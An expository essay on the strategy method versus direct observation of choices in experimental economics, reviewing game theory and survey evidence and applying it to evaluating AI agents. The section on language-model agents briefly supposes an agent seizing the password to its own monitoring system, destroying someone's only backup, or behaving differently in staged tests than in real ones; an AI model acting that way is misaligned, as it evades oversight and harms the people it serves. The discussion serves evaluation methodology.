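# Asking AI agents for full conditional policies or observing their choices

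## Two ways to learn what an agent would do

The strategy method and the direct-response method are two ways to find out how an agent behaves when its choice depends on what has happened before. With the strategy method, an experimenter asks the agent for a decision in every situation that could arise, before anyone knows which one will. With the direct-response method, also called direct elicitation, the experimenter lets events unfold and records only the choice the agent makes in the situation that comes up. Economists have used both methods on human subjects for decades, and people who evaluate AI systems can now use them too. The two methods don't always give the same results. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 experimental comparisons, of which sixteen found no difference in behaviour, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed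 evidence.

### One responder, two sets of data

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say 10 units. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest; if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people reject low ones.

Suppose offers come in whole units and a responder would refuse anything below 3. With the strategy method, she fills in a sheet with eleven boxes, one for each possible offer. With direct response, she sees one offer, perhaps 4, and gives one answer.

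| Offer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy method | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct response | | | | | yes | | | | | | |

The single answer leaves many policies possible. Eleven yes-or-no answers can combine in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, and half of those include accepting 4. If the experimenter assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept every higher one, only twelve patterns remain (the lowest acceptable offer is 0, or 1, and so on up to 10, or no offer is acceptable), and accepting 4 fits five of them. Without some such assumption, the experimenter learns nothing about how the responder would have treated any other offer. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a responder who rejects an offer of $2.

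Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in 1993 that bears on the assumption that each responder has a single cut-off. Mitzkewitz (2018) reprints it in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*. A die set the sum at anything from 1 to 6 units, and only the proposer learned the result. Responders marked "accept" or "reject" against each of the thirteen possible offers, from 0 to 6 in steps of a half. Of the 320 sheets, all but 10 had a single cut-off. In a second version, the responder saw what the proposer demanded for himself, and 13.75% of the sheets rejected some whole-number demands while accepting higher ones that ended in a half. This pattern makes sense because the sum was always a whole number, so a demand of 3 might take everything, whereas a demand of 3.5 had to leave the responder at least 0.5. An experimenter who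 collected one answer per responder and filled in the rest by assuming a cut-off would have been wrong about these people.

Game theorists call the boxes on such a sheet *information sets*. An information set is a point at which a player must choose, distinguished from other such points by what the player knows. In the ordinary ultimatum game, each possible offer is one information set. In the version with the die, a responder who faces an offer of 2 can't tell whether the sum is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, so those five cases form one information set and she has to give the same answer in all of them.

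A *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may face. Economists call this a "strategy", which the textbook section *Representations of Games* defines as a function from information sets to actions. A situation is *on the path* if the players reach it when they actually play and *off the path* if they don't. In the table, the offer of 4 is on the path and the other ten offers are off it.

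Choices that are never reached in play can still affect the outcome. If a proposer offers 4 because he expects an offer of 1 to be refused, that refusal never happens, so no record of play will contain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes two ways of reading a game with successive moves. Players either wait until they reach an information set and decide there, or make a complete plan in advance. Direct response uses the first approach, and the strategy method uses the second.

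The strategy method has two versions when a player may have to move more than once. Suppose two players take turns and either can end the game on any of their turns. The *full* strategy method asks a player for a decision at each of her turns, including those she would never reach because she had already chosen to stop. The *reduced* strategy method, as Hu and colleagues use the term, merges plans that lead to the same outcomes, so the player only names the turn at which she would stop.

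### The other games

Three more games come up again and again in this literature.

In the trust game, a first mover can send money to a second mover, the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second mover decides how much to send back. In a simplified version that Brandts and Charness describe, each player starts with 10 units and the first mover sends all or nothing. If the first mover sends the 10 units, the second mover receives 50.

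In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and see the results of earlier ones. Each can punish a defection in a later round, which can make cooperation worthwhile if neither knows which round will be the last.

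In the public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the members. Each unit contributed earns the group more than one unit but returns less than one to the contributor.

The size of a full policy varies enormously across these games. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it is one choice. In a ten-round version, each round has four possible outcomes, so a player could face 1 + 4 + 16 + … = 349,525 different histories. That is too many to specify a choice for each, so researchers ask for a rule instead. A popular kind is the *memory-1 strategy*, which depends only on the previous round. It needs just five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Researchers can also have the player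 write a computer program, which is closer to how the strategy method began.

### Selten's procedure and its simpler successor

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. According to Brandts and Charness, he meant it to improve on an older technique in which subjects played normally and wrote down a reason for every choice. Researchers then sorted the reasons into classes, which gave only a coarse picture of how people decided. In Selten's procedure, subjects first played the game until they understood it. They then each wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters, and revised it as the experiment went on.

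A later study by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Gerald Uhlich, which Mitzkewitz also reprints, shows how much work this took. Twenty-four economics students in Bonn took a semester-long seminar on a two-firm market in the summer of 1987. In each of 20 periods, both firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Almost all the students played all 20 periods three times, a week apart, against changing anonymous opponents. Then they programmed strategies for both firms. The programs competed in three tournaments, and between tournaments the students studied printouts of their games and rewrote their code.

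For the typical final program, the author had picked a pair of outputs that seemed fair. The program moved towards that point when the opponent moved towards it, and away when the opponent moved away. It neither predicted the opponent's output nor maximised anything. This strategy would be hard to infer from records of play, because very many pairs of strategies can produce the same sequence of outputs.

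The experience seems to have mattered too. In a 1988 tournament by Fader and Hauser, participants submitted a program once, without having played the game, and their programs had no typical structure. Selten and his co-authors suggest lack of experience as the reason, but only tentatively, because the games were different. The Bonn students, however, had been learning from each other for months, so their 24 programs were not independent, and Selten and his co-authors concede that another group might have arrived at different strategies.

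Most experimenters now use a much simpler method than Selten's. Mitzkewitz and Nagel still asked for a complete strategy but dropped the phase of actual play because they considered their games easy to understand. Brandts and Charness trace the current use of the term "strategy method" to that paper. The term now usually means that subjects read the rules and then state a decision for each situation on a list. This takes far less work, but it measures something different. Selten's students submitted plans that they had tested and repaired, while a subject in a modern experiment may be giving a first reaction to a hypothetical. An evaluator who asks a language model for its policy without letting it play first is using the modern variant.

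### Sixty-six answers or five

A game from Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) illustrates the practical appeal of the strategy method. The first mover can end the game, giving both players 550 units, or let the responder decide. The responder then chooses between 400 units for each player and a split of 750 for the first mover and 375 for the responder. Charness and Rabin ran the game with 44 people in Barcelona and 22 in Berkeley. Everyone played both roles, with different partners, which made 66 pairs.

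Only five first movers passed the decision on, so with direct response only five responders would have had anything to decide. Charness and Rabin told every responder that her choice would count only if the first mover had passed, and asked her to choose as if he had. Of the 66 responders, 59 took the equal split and 7 gave up 25 units so that the first mover could have 750. Five responders picked at random from the 66 would include none of those seven a little over half the time, so an experimenter using direct response could easily have concluded that nobody makes the generous choice.

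It was no accident that this situation hardly ever arose. Given what the responders actually chose, passing was worth 424 units on average to a first mover in Barcelona and 463 in Berkeley, against a certain 550. The responders' policy off the path was itself a good reason to stay off it. (The five people who passed were all among the seven who made the generous choice when they were responders, so perhaps they expected others to be like themselves.)

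The value of the extra 61 answers is uncertain. Charness and Rabin did not believe the method had much effect on their results. Brandts and Charness, using the same game as their example, leave open whether such answers resemble the ones that direct response would have produced.

### When the agent is a language model

Evaluators of AI agents have the same problem, often in a worse form, because the situations that matter most may almost never arise in ordinary use. An agent that manages a company's servers might find the password to the system that monitors it, or notice that the fastest way to finish a job would destroy someone's only backup. If such a situation arises once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who watches 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The evaluator would have to watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but would need only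 one question to ask the agent what it would do.

An evaluator can also stage the rare situation and record what the agent does. In the Charness and Rabin game, this would mean telling responders that the first mover had passed when he hadn't. Brandts and Charness note that experimental economists forbid this kind of deception. With an AI agent, the evaluator can supply a simulated partner or a folder of invented files. This is still direct response, but it deals with rarity only for situations the evaluator has thought of. It also assumes that the agent treats the staged version like the real one.

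The agent here is a language model, which takes in a text called its *context*. The context holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software has put there. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To make the model an agent, the software treats some of the output as actions, such as a move in a game or a command to run. It carries out these actions and adds the results to the context.

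The model's context therefore plays the role of the information set, but contexts divide situations much more finely than a game theorist's information sets do. "You receive 3 of the 10 units" and "the other player keeps 7 of the 10 units" describe the same offer, but they are different inputs to the model and may get different answers. So an evaluator has to decide which wordings count as the same situation before calling the model's choices inconsistent.

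The other is that a single answer is only one random draw from the answers a model might give. If a model accepts an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, the evaluator will see a refusal three times in ten, even if the model and the question stay the same. Evaluators can estimate the acceptance rate by asking repeatedly. Ten draws will usually contain between five and nine acceptances, and the rate in a hundred draws will normally be within about nine percentage points of the true one. Evaluators have an advantage over economists here, because software can restart a model from exactly the same context each time, whereas a person who answers the same question a hundred times remembers the earlier answers.

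That only works if the earlier answers are absent from the context. When a model writes out its whole policy in one reply, each answer becomes part of the context for the next. So by the offer of 3, its context already includes its refusals of 0, 1 and 2, which a model offered 3 during play would not have seen. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about each situation in a separate conversation and then assembling the answers, which is called node-by-node questioning.

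## When the two methods should agree, and what breaks the agreement

In the simplest case, a person who plans ahead and a person who waits should make the same choices. Take the responder who refuses any offer below 3 out of 10. She might do this because she dislikes getting less than the other player. Suppose accepting an offer is worth her share minus half the gap between the two shares, and refusing is worth 0. An offer of 2 leaves the proposer with 8, so accepting is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and she refuses. An offer of 3 leaves him with 7, so accepting is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she accepts.

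With direct response, she makes this comparison once, for the offer in front of her. With the strategy method she chooses a whole plan, whose value is an average over the offers she might get:

V(plan) = Σ p(I) × u(I, a_I)

The sum is over her information sets. For each information set I, p(I) is the probability that she reaches it, a_I is the action she has planned there, and u(I, a_I) is the value to her of taking that action there.

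Each answer on her sheet appears in only one term of the sum. Suppose she expects an offer of 2 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.6. A plan to accept everything is worth −0.1 + 0.3 + 3 = 3.2. Refusing the offer of 2 instead removes the −0.1 and raises the total to 3.3. If she expected an offer of 2 with probability 0.9, the same change would gain her 0.9. So the probability affects how much an answer matters but not which answer is better. She can fill in each box as though that offer had already arrived, which is how she decides under direct response.

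A player who moves several times has a harder problem, because her early moves affect which later ones she reaches. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, states the general result for games in which players see all earlier moves. If a player gives every possible sequence of the others' moves positive probability, her best advance plan matches her best step-by-step choices at every point that her own moves allow her to reach. The result doesn't determine her answers at other points, so a player who plans to stop at her second turn can write anything for her fourth.

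All this relies on assumptions that can each fail. Every p(I) must be above zero and stay the same whatever she plans. The value of an action must depend only on what happens and be the same in advance as on arrival. She must also do the sum correctly.

### Situations the agent thinks impossible

If the responder is certain that nobody will offer her 1, then p(I) is zero for that offer and neither answer adds anything to the sum, so she could tick the box at random. She might tick "accept" on her sheet but would refuse the offer if it arrived, even though her preferences had not changed.

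If every offer has at least a small positive probability, the two methods should agree in theory, but the data may still differ. If a responder thinks an offer of 2 has a one in a thousand chance, a wrong answer for that offer lowers her expected payoff by a thousandth of a unit, which is hardly worth the effort of reading the row.

Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, proposes a standard of rationality that deals with information sets that have zero probability. A structurally rational player treats every information set as possible, if arbitrarily unlikely, and picks a plan that is best under some such set of tiny probabilities. Siniscalchi also designs a version of the strategy method for these players. Everyone reports a strategy, then the experimenter picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the others' reported strategies. A lottery decides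 whether the chosen player can earn her payoff from the game, the payoff from a side bet about the others' strategies, or a bonus for following her own reported strategy.

A player's report doesn't bind her, so it works as a forecast she has a reason to get right. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players will report strategies consistent with their play, and that the extra payments don't change which strategies are rational in the original game. The proof doesn't cover players who only maximise their payoff given what they expect to happen, because someone who is sure a bet will be called off doesn't care which side he takes.

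A more obvious remedy is to make the unlikely situation happen now and then, but Siniscalchi warns that this can change how people reason about it. In one of his examples, Ann can take a safe option that gives 2 to each player, or she can enter a game in which she and Bob each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. When Ann gives up a guaranteed 2, Bob can infer that she is aiming for 3, so he should choose B. If the experimenter takes away the safe option, Bob can no longer infer anything from Ann's entry, and he may well choose S. An evaluator who drops an AI agent into a staged situation runs the same risk, because if the situation had arisen on its own, the agent might have drawn conclusions from how it came about.

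### One answer that changes the worth of another

The sum also fails if the responder cares about her answers to offers that are never made. Chen and Schonger give an example in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, where the responder has a sense of duty. A proposer has 50 units and can offer either 10 or 25. The responder gets a psychic benefit b, between 0 and 10, as long as she has neither accepted the unfair offer of 10 nor committed to accepting it.

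With direct response, he receives the offer of 10 units and accepts it because b is less than 10. With the strategy method, he has to compare plans. Let p be the probability he assigns to the low offer.

| Plan | Worth if 10 comes | Worth if 25 comes | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both offers | 10 | 25 | 25 − 15p |
| Accept only 25 | b | 25 + b | 25 + b − 25p |

The plan to refuse the low offer is worth b − 10p more than the plan to accept both offers, so he chooses it whenever p is below 0.1b. With b = 4 and p = 0.2, accepting both offers is worth 22 and accepting only the fair one 24. Yet he would have accepted 10 if he had actually been offered it. A proposer who understood this would offer 10 and keep 40 under direct response, but offer 25 under the strategy method.

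The example assumes that b stays the same size however unlikely the low offer is. Chen and Schonger state this assumption in a footnote and cite Kant's categorical imperative as an example of a motive that works this way. If the responder enjoyed only the refusals he carried out, planning to refuse would give him a probability p of gaining b and losing 10. His expected net gain would be p(b − 10), which is negative for every b in the allowed range, so the two methods would agree again.

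If the assumption does hold, it has an awkward consequence. The expected cost of the high-minded answer is 10p, which shrinks towards nothing as the situation becomes rarer, while the pleasure of having given that answer stays at b. Rare situations are the ones for which experimenters most want the strategy method, and they are also the ones where a flattering answer is cheapest. (The companion paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, reports a meta-analysis in which people accepted ultimatum offers more often under direct response, by 20 percentage points. That is the direction the duty example predicts.)

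Chen and Schonger's general condition is that each player's utility under the strategy method equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility from the same sequence of events under direct response. When it holds, the two methods set the same strategic problem. The condition implies that two sheets that lead to the same events must be equally good for the person who fills them in. People who care only about money meet it, and so does the responder who dislikes unequal shares.

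The two methods can agree even when a responder has strong feelings. One of Chen and Schonger's responders supports an extremist group and wants to share her money with anyone who professes to support it too, but not with anyone who condemns it. The methods agree for her because her feelings depend on what the other player actually said. In another example, a proposer splits $4 either evenly or 3 to 1, and the responder feels dishonoured if she accepts the single dollar. If she feels this only when she actually accepts it, the methods still agree. If she also feels dishonoured by committing in advance to accept it, the strategy method has a second equilibrium, in which she commits to refusing the dollar and the proposer offers the even split.

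### Plans that others can see

So far the proposer has made his offer without knowing the responder's plan. If he can read or guess it, the probability of each offer in the sum depends on her plan, so she can no longer choose her answer to each offer separately.

Suppose both players care only about money and offers come in whole units out of 10. If the proposer reads in the responder's plan that she will accept any offer of at least 1, he offers 1. If he reads that she will refuse anything below 5, he offers 5. The tougher plan earns her 4 units more, even though she never has to refuse an offer. But if a proposer hasn't read the plan, or doesn't believe it, and offers 1, she gets 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. An experimenter who collected her plan would record a refusal of 1, while one who showed her the actual offer would record an acceptance. Each response served her interests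 when the experimenter asked for it.

A binding plan to refuse low offers can earn more than a plan to accept everything, even if many proposers don't believe it. If a fraction q of proposers offer 1 regardless and the others offer 5 in response to the plan, refusing low offers earns 5(1 − q) on average, while accepting everything earns 1. The plan to refuse therefore earns more as long as fewer than 80% of proposers ignore it.

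Game theorists call a threat *incredible* if the player would not want to carry it out when the time came. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* illustrates this with a game in which player 1 enters or exits, and player 2 fights or caves if player 1 enters. If player 1 enters, player 2 does better by caving. The game still has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 exits because player 2 plans to fight. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only their own plan. Planning to fight does not lower player 2's payoff here, because player 1 exits and player 2 never has to fight. *Subgame perfect* equilibrium is stricter and excludes this pair of plans, because it requires each plan to be best from every point in the game onwards.

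The strategy method may encourage such threats even when nobody sees the sheet. A player who must choose "fight" or "cave" in advance, and expects the other player to stay out, has nothing to lose by choosing "fight". In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994) showed subjects two-person games either as a tree, with moves in sequence, or as a table, with both players choosing at once. Subjects were much more likely to use non-credible threats, and to fear them, when they saw the table.

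Schotter and his co-authors were surprised to find the strongest effect in the simplest game, where the two versions should be easiest to recognize as the same. Brandts and Charness describe that game as having two stages, with a safe strategy for one player and a threat that was not credible for the other. In two more complicated games with three stages, the effect weakened or disappeared. The experiment compared a table with a tree, not a filled-in sheet with actual play, so it is indirect evidence about the strategy method. Brandts and Charness also report a study by Cooper and Van Huyck in which the tree had a different and smaller effect. First movers more often chose the option that gave the second mover a choice, while second movers behaved the same in both versions.

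A player can also announce a plan without being bound by it. Traditional analyses predict that such messages have no effect, because talk doesn't change what the player will want to do later. *Credible Threats* (2025) extends a theory of anger to these messages. In its experiment, the second mover can send free-form messages before the first mover decides how much to take. If having a threat ignored makes people angrier, they may carry it out.

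### The best policy and the best act

Philosophers have argued for decades about a case with the same structure as the visible plan. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in the desert, that he always does what is best for himself, and that he can't lie convincingly. He promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home, to be paid on arrival. But he knows that once he is home he will have no reason to pay. The stranger can see this too, and drives off without him.

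Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put numbers on "Parfit's hitchhiker" in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Being left in the desert costs the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will pay. A policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and a policy of not paying has an expected cost of $990,000. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. But a traveller who is already in town can keep $1,000 by walking away.

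Parfit holds that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will later act irrationally. In an example he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. On this view, the traveller should, if he can, become someone who pays, although paying is still a mistake.

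Causal decision theorists reach a similar verdict, because they judge an act by its effects and the payment comes too late to cause the rescue. They can recommend signing a binding contract in the desert, but not paying in town without one.

David Gauthier disagrees in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, at least when others can partly see what sort of person you are. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend paying, but for a different reason. The driver's prediction and the traveller's act both depend on how the traveller makes decisions, so he should choose the answer that gives the best outcome when it applies to both. Critics object that the traveller in town would be paying $1,000 for a rescue that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the driver wouldn't rescue travellers who accept this objection,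 because the driver would predict that they won't pay.

Under the strategy method, the traveller chooses in the desert whether to pay the driver after reaching town, while under direct response it chooses once it is in town. An agent that reasons as Parfit describes could sincerely choose a policy of paying and then decline to pay, while one that follows Gauthier, or Yudkowsky and Soares, would choose to pay under both methods. So an evaluator who sees a mismatch can't conclude that the agent lied about its policy. A driver who can predict the traveller's choice is plausible when the traveller is a language model, since anyone with a copy of the model can run it in a simulated town a hundred times before offering the lift.

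### Feelings and beliefs that change on arrival

A responder may also value the same action differently once the offer is real. Suppose she expects 5, and each unit of disappointment makes refusing worth one unit more to her. If she is offered 2, refusing is worth 3 and accepting is worth 2, so she refuses. If she fills in a sheet of responses before seeing any offer, she isn't yet disappointed, so refusing 2 is worth 0 and she writes "accept".

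Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) tested this idea with a small ultimatum game. They varied how much the responder would get from the default split, since a higher amount should raise her expectations and make a greedy offer more frustrating. They also had some responders choose after seeing the greedy offer and others choose while only imagining it. According to Bocconi University's *Anger can hurt us and others*, the comparison matched the prediction that imagining a bad offer is not enough to cause the frustration that leads people to refuse it.

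Anger therefore makes people refuse more when they choose during play than when they write out a full policy, and duty has the opposite effect. An experiment that finds no average difference between the methods could contain some people driven by anger and others driven by duty.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) reviews a mathematical framework for motives like these, in which preferences depend directly on people's beliefs. The framework covers reciprocity and self-esteem as well as emotions. A sheet can also confuse what a responder wants to happen with what she will do. If she knows her own temper, she may predict that she will refuse an offer of 2 and still prefer, while she is calm, to bind herself to accept it. The ordinary strategy method elicits that preference, whereas Siniscalchi's bonus rewards her for saying what she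 will do.

Changes in belief are less of a problem in theory. An offer of 1 might lead the responder to think that proposers are greedier than she had believed, but a careful responder can allow for that by working out, for each box, what she would learn from the offer. This takes more work than responding to a single offer. In Mitzkewitz and Nagel's game with the die, for instance, she has to judge what each of the thirteen offers would suggest about the proposer. If she skips this step, she will fill in the sheet using beliefs that she would have dropped on seeing the actual offer.

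### The questionnaire itself

A subject who faces a long list may get tired, or may decide that each answer is worth little effort because only one will count. Chen and Schonger cite some researchers who suggest that the strategy method makes people think harder and others who suggest that it makes them think less.

Seeing the options together also invites comparison. Brandts and Charness describe Blount and Bazerman's study of a $10 ultimatum game. When responders named the smallest amount they would accept, the median answer was $5.00. When they instead made a series of choices about specific offers, their median cut-off was $2.50. Blount and Bazerman attribute the gap to people caring less about fairness when they compare two outcomes side by side than when they consider each one alone. Two ways of asking for a policy can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of two. Neither format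 was direct response, so the study doesn't show which answer is closer to how these people would have behaved.

Even removing redundant plans from the list can change a player's choice. In a game that Battigalli analyses, player 1 can end the game with 2 for each player or pass to player 2. Both players get 7 if player 2 then makes two correct moves in a row, and nothing if she makes a wrong one. Suppose player 1 assumes that player 2 chooses at random. If he imagines a coin toss at each of her moves, the chance of getting 7 is one in four, so passing is worth 1.75 on average and he ends the game. The reduced strategy method gives player 2 only three plans, because a plan with a wrong first move needs no instruction for the second. If player 1 imagines a random pick from those three, passing is worth 7/3, or about 2.33, so he passes.

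The example comes from the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and each higher type responds to a mixture of the types below it. Lin and Palfrey showed that this model can make different predictions when players move in sequence and when they use the reduced method. Battigalli proves that the difference disappears if player 2 chooses from the full list of four plans. So an experimenter who shortens the list to save subjects effort may change what their opponents do.

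### Does the table contain everything that matters?

These examples reflect an old dispute about whether the *strategic form* of a game, also called the normal form, contains everything a rational player needs. The strategic form is a table that lists every plan each player could adopt and the payoffs from every combination of plans, but leaves out the order of moves. If the table does contain everything a rational player needs, the strategy method loses nothing.

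Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens defended this view in 1986. They argued, as quoted by Chen and Schonger, that an outcome matters for a decision only through the utilities it gives the players, not through the history that led to it. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) rejects the view in its title but describes an older defence of it that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to this defence, nothing is lost by assuming that all players draw up their plans at the start, simultaneously and independently, which is very nearly what the strategy method has them do.

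The table alone can be enough to rule out an incredible threat. In the entry game, "fight" never does better than "cave", and it does worse if player 1 enters. Game theorists call such a plan *weakly dominated*, and striking it out removes the threat without looking at the order of moves. Chen and Schonger cite a more general theorem by Moulin and Rochet. It covers games in which players see all earlier moves and in which two endings can be equally good for one player only if they are equally good for everyone. In these games, repeatedly striking out weakly dominated plans leads to the same payoffs as reasoning backwards from the last move. Similar reasoning works with the table for Ann and Bob's game. Entering and then choosing S can never earn Ann more than 1, so Bob can rule it out and expect B if she enters.

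Selten himself took the other side in 1988, when he and John Harsanyi argued that the solution of a game with successive moves has to depend on the sequence. The entry game shows why one might agree with them. In the table, player 2 has a reason to rule out "fight" only if she thinks player 1 might enter. If she is certain that he won't, her two plans are equally good. In the sequential game, she would still have to choose if he entered, even if she had been certain that he wouldn't. Siniscalchi's standard of rationality also depends on the tree, because the tree determines which surprises a player has to take seriously.

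Different trees can share the same reduced table, but *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* shows that the table still preserves a property called strategic independence. Roughly, this means a player can change what she would do in a certain situation without affecting what happens if that situation doesn't arise. Theorists can use this property to find counterparts of information sets and subgames in the table.

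Chen and Schonger argue that experimenters can't rely on Kohlberg and Mertens's argument for the table, even if it is right, because it concerns utilities and an experimenter controls only the money. If a responder takes pride in her sheet, the true table contains payoffs that the experimenter never wrote down. They suggest running a pilot with both methods to see whether the answers diverge before collecting more data with the strategy method alone. They also allow that some decisions naturally take the form of a plan, as when people drafting a contract have to settle in advance what will happen in every contingency.

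## What comparisons between groups of people found

Theory allows the two methods to give the same results or to differ in either direction, so only experiments can show the size and direction of any difference. The usual experiment has one group of people write down a response to each possible move while another group responds to actual moves, and then compares the groups' averages. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons and classed 16 as showing no difference, 4 as showing a clear difference, and 9 as inconclusive.

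They call this sorting crude. A study can fail to show a clear difference because the two methods produce similar results or because it had too few subjects to detect a gap. In one of the nine mixed studies, Meidinger, Robin and Ruffieux ran a trust game in which 8 of 19 responders cooperated under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method. The gap was 16 percentage points, but with 19 people in each group, only a gap of about 30 points or more would have been statistically significant.

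Brandts and Charness also tested their tally against a coin toss. If a comparison were as likely to find a difference as not, a split of sixteen to four would be very unlikely (p = 0.007). But a coin toss is an odd benchmark, because if the methods never differed, only about one test in twenty would come out significant by chance. If each of the 29 studies had run one test, that would give one or two clear differences. The tally of four clear differences and nine partial ones is higher, although many of the studies ran several tests and so had more chances to find a difference.

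Six of the 29 comparisons also tested whether people stick to their own plans, by letting them revise a stated strategy or choose again after stating it. Five of these six are in the "no difference" group. Excluding all six leaves eleven comparisons with no difference, eight with mixed results and four with clear differences, which is much less reassuring.

### Where the gaps were large

Some differences in the survey are very large. The table shows results from Brandts and Charness's own 2003 experiment and from studies by Brosig, Weimann and Yang; Casari and Cason; Güth, Huck and Müller; and Oxoby and McLeish.

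| Experiment | What the second mover did | Direct response | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandts and Charness, 2003 | Punished a hostile move after a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
| Brandts and Charness, 2003 | Punished a hostile move after an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Brosig and colleagues | Punished a selfish move when this was cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Güth and colleagues | Refused an unequal split | 44% | 30% |
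| Oxoby and McLeish | Refused an offer of 2 out of 10 | 100% | 61% |
| Casari and Cason | Average amount returned in a trust game | 12.6 | 7.4 |

In the 2003 experiment, one player sent a message about what he intended to do, both players chose, and the other player could then pay to punish him. Players punished roughly twice as often when they responded directly as when they stated a full conditional policy in advance. Deception also doubled the rate of punishment under both methods. The choice of method therefore affected the estimate of how often people punish liars, but not the finding that they punish liars more.

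Brosig and her colleagues ran two versions of a game in which the first mover could make a generous or a selfish choice. After a selfish choice in the first version, the responder could take 7 marks and leave the first mover with 10, or punish him by giving up 2 of her 7 marks to leave him 4 marks in debt. None of the responders who planned in advance chose to punish, while 42% of those who faced the selfish move did. In the second version, punishing cost the responder all 7 marks, and hardly anyone did it under either method.

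Casari and Cason used the simplified trust game in which the first mover sends all or none of his 10 units. A first mover who sent them got back 12.6 on average in the direct-response data, a profit of 2.6, but 7.4 in the strategy-method data, a loss of 2.6.

The survey's fifth study of punishment is by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. Groups of three played a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to sanction each other. About the same share of cooperators punished under both methods, but their sanctions against defectors were nearly twice as heavy under direct response. All five studies found more punishment under direct response, which would happen one time in 32 if either direction were equally likely. The result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because Brandts and Charness checked several features of the studies for a pattern. They found no such pattern when they compared all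 the games that involved emotions with those that didn't.

All four clear differences between the methods came from the 13 comparisons with at most two contingent choices, and none came from the 16 with three or more. Brandts and Charness had expected the methods to agree more closely when people made fewer contingent choices, because it is easier to imagine yourself in two situations than in twenty. They cautiously conclude that differences are more likely when people make fewer such choices.

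This may have little to do with the number of contingent choices. Four of the five punishment studies had one or two contingent choices, and two of those four found clear differences. The other two clear differences came from Casari and Cason's trust game and a game about when to stop, and two studies are too few to support a rule about the number of choices. Three of the four clear differences also came from games that people played only once, so lack of practice might matter as well.

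### More acceptances under direct response

Chen and Schonger ran their own experiments and got a different result. In the first experiment in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, 156 people recruited online played an ultimatum game over 50 cents. The proposers didn't know which method the responders would use, so their offers could not depend on it. Responders accepted about 92% of offers under direct response and 71% under the strategy method, a gap of 20 percentage points. There were only 78 responders, and the plausible range for the gap, based on the standard error, is roughly 4 to 37 points.

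The second experiment, run in a Magdeburg laboratory with 418 people and a stake of one euro, compared direct response with two kinds of sheet. On one sheet, the responder accepted or refused each of eleven possible offers, and on the other she named the smallest offer she would accept. Chen and Schonger also varied the wording. Half the groups read about a "proposer" and a "respondent", and the other half about a "dictator" and a "subject" (in German, *Untertan*, the subject of a ruler). After adjusting for the size of the offer, they report that acceptance was 18 points higher under direct response with the neutral words and 27 points higher with the loaded ones. The 9-point difference is only marginally significant.

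The sizes of these gaps depend heavily on the adjustment for offer size. Each direct-response responder gave one answer, usually about an offer of 40 or 50 cents, while each sheet recorded eleven, covering offers from 0 to 100 cents. Chen and Schonger's main adjustment assumes that every extra ten cents raises the acceptance rate by the same amount.

A responder who refuses anything below 40 cents and accepts everything else would accept seven of the eleven offers, or 64%. The best straight line through her answers gives her a 64% chance of accepting the middle offer, an even split, though she would certainly accept it. The adjustment can therefore make people who fill in sheets look harsher than they are at the offers that proposers tend to make.

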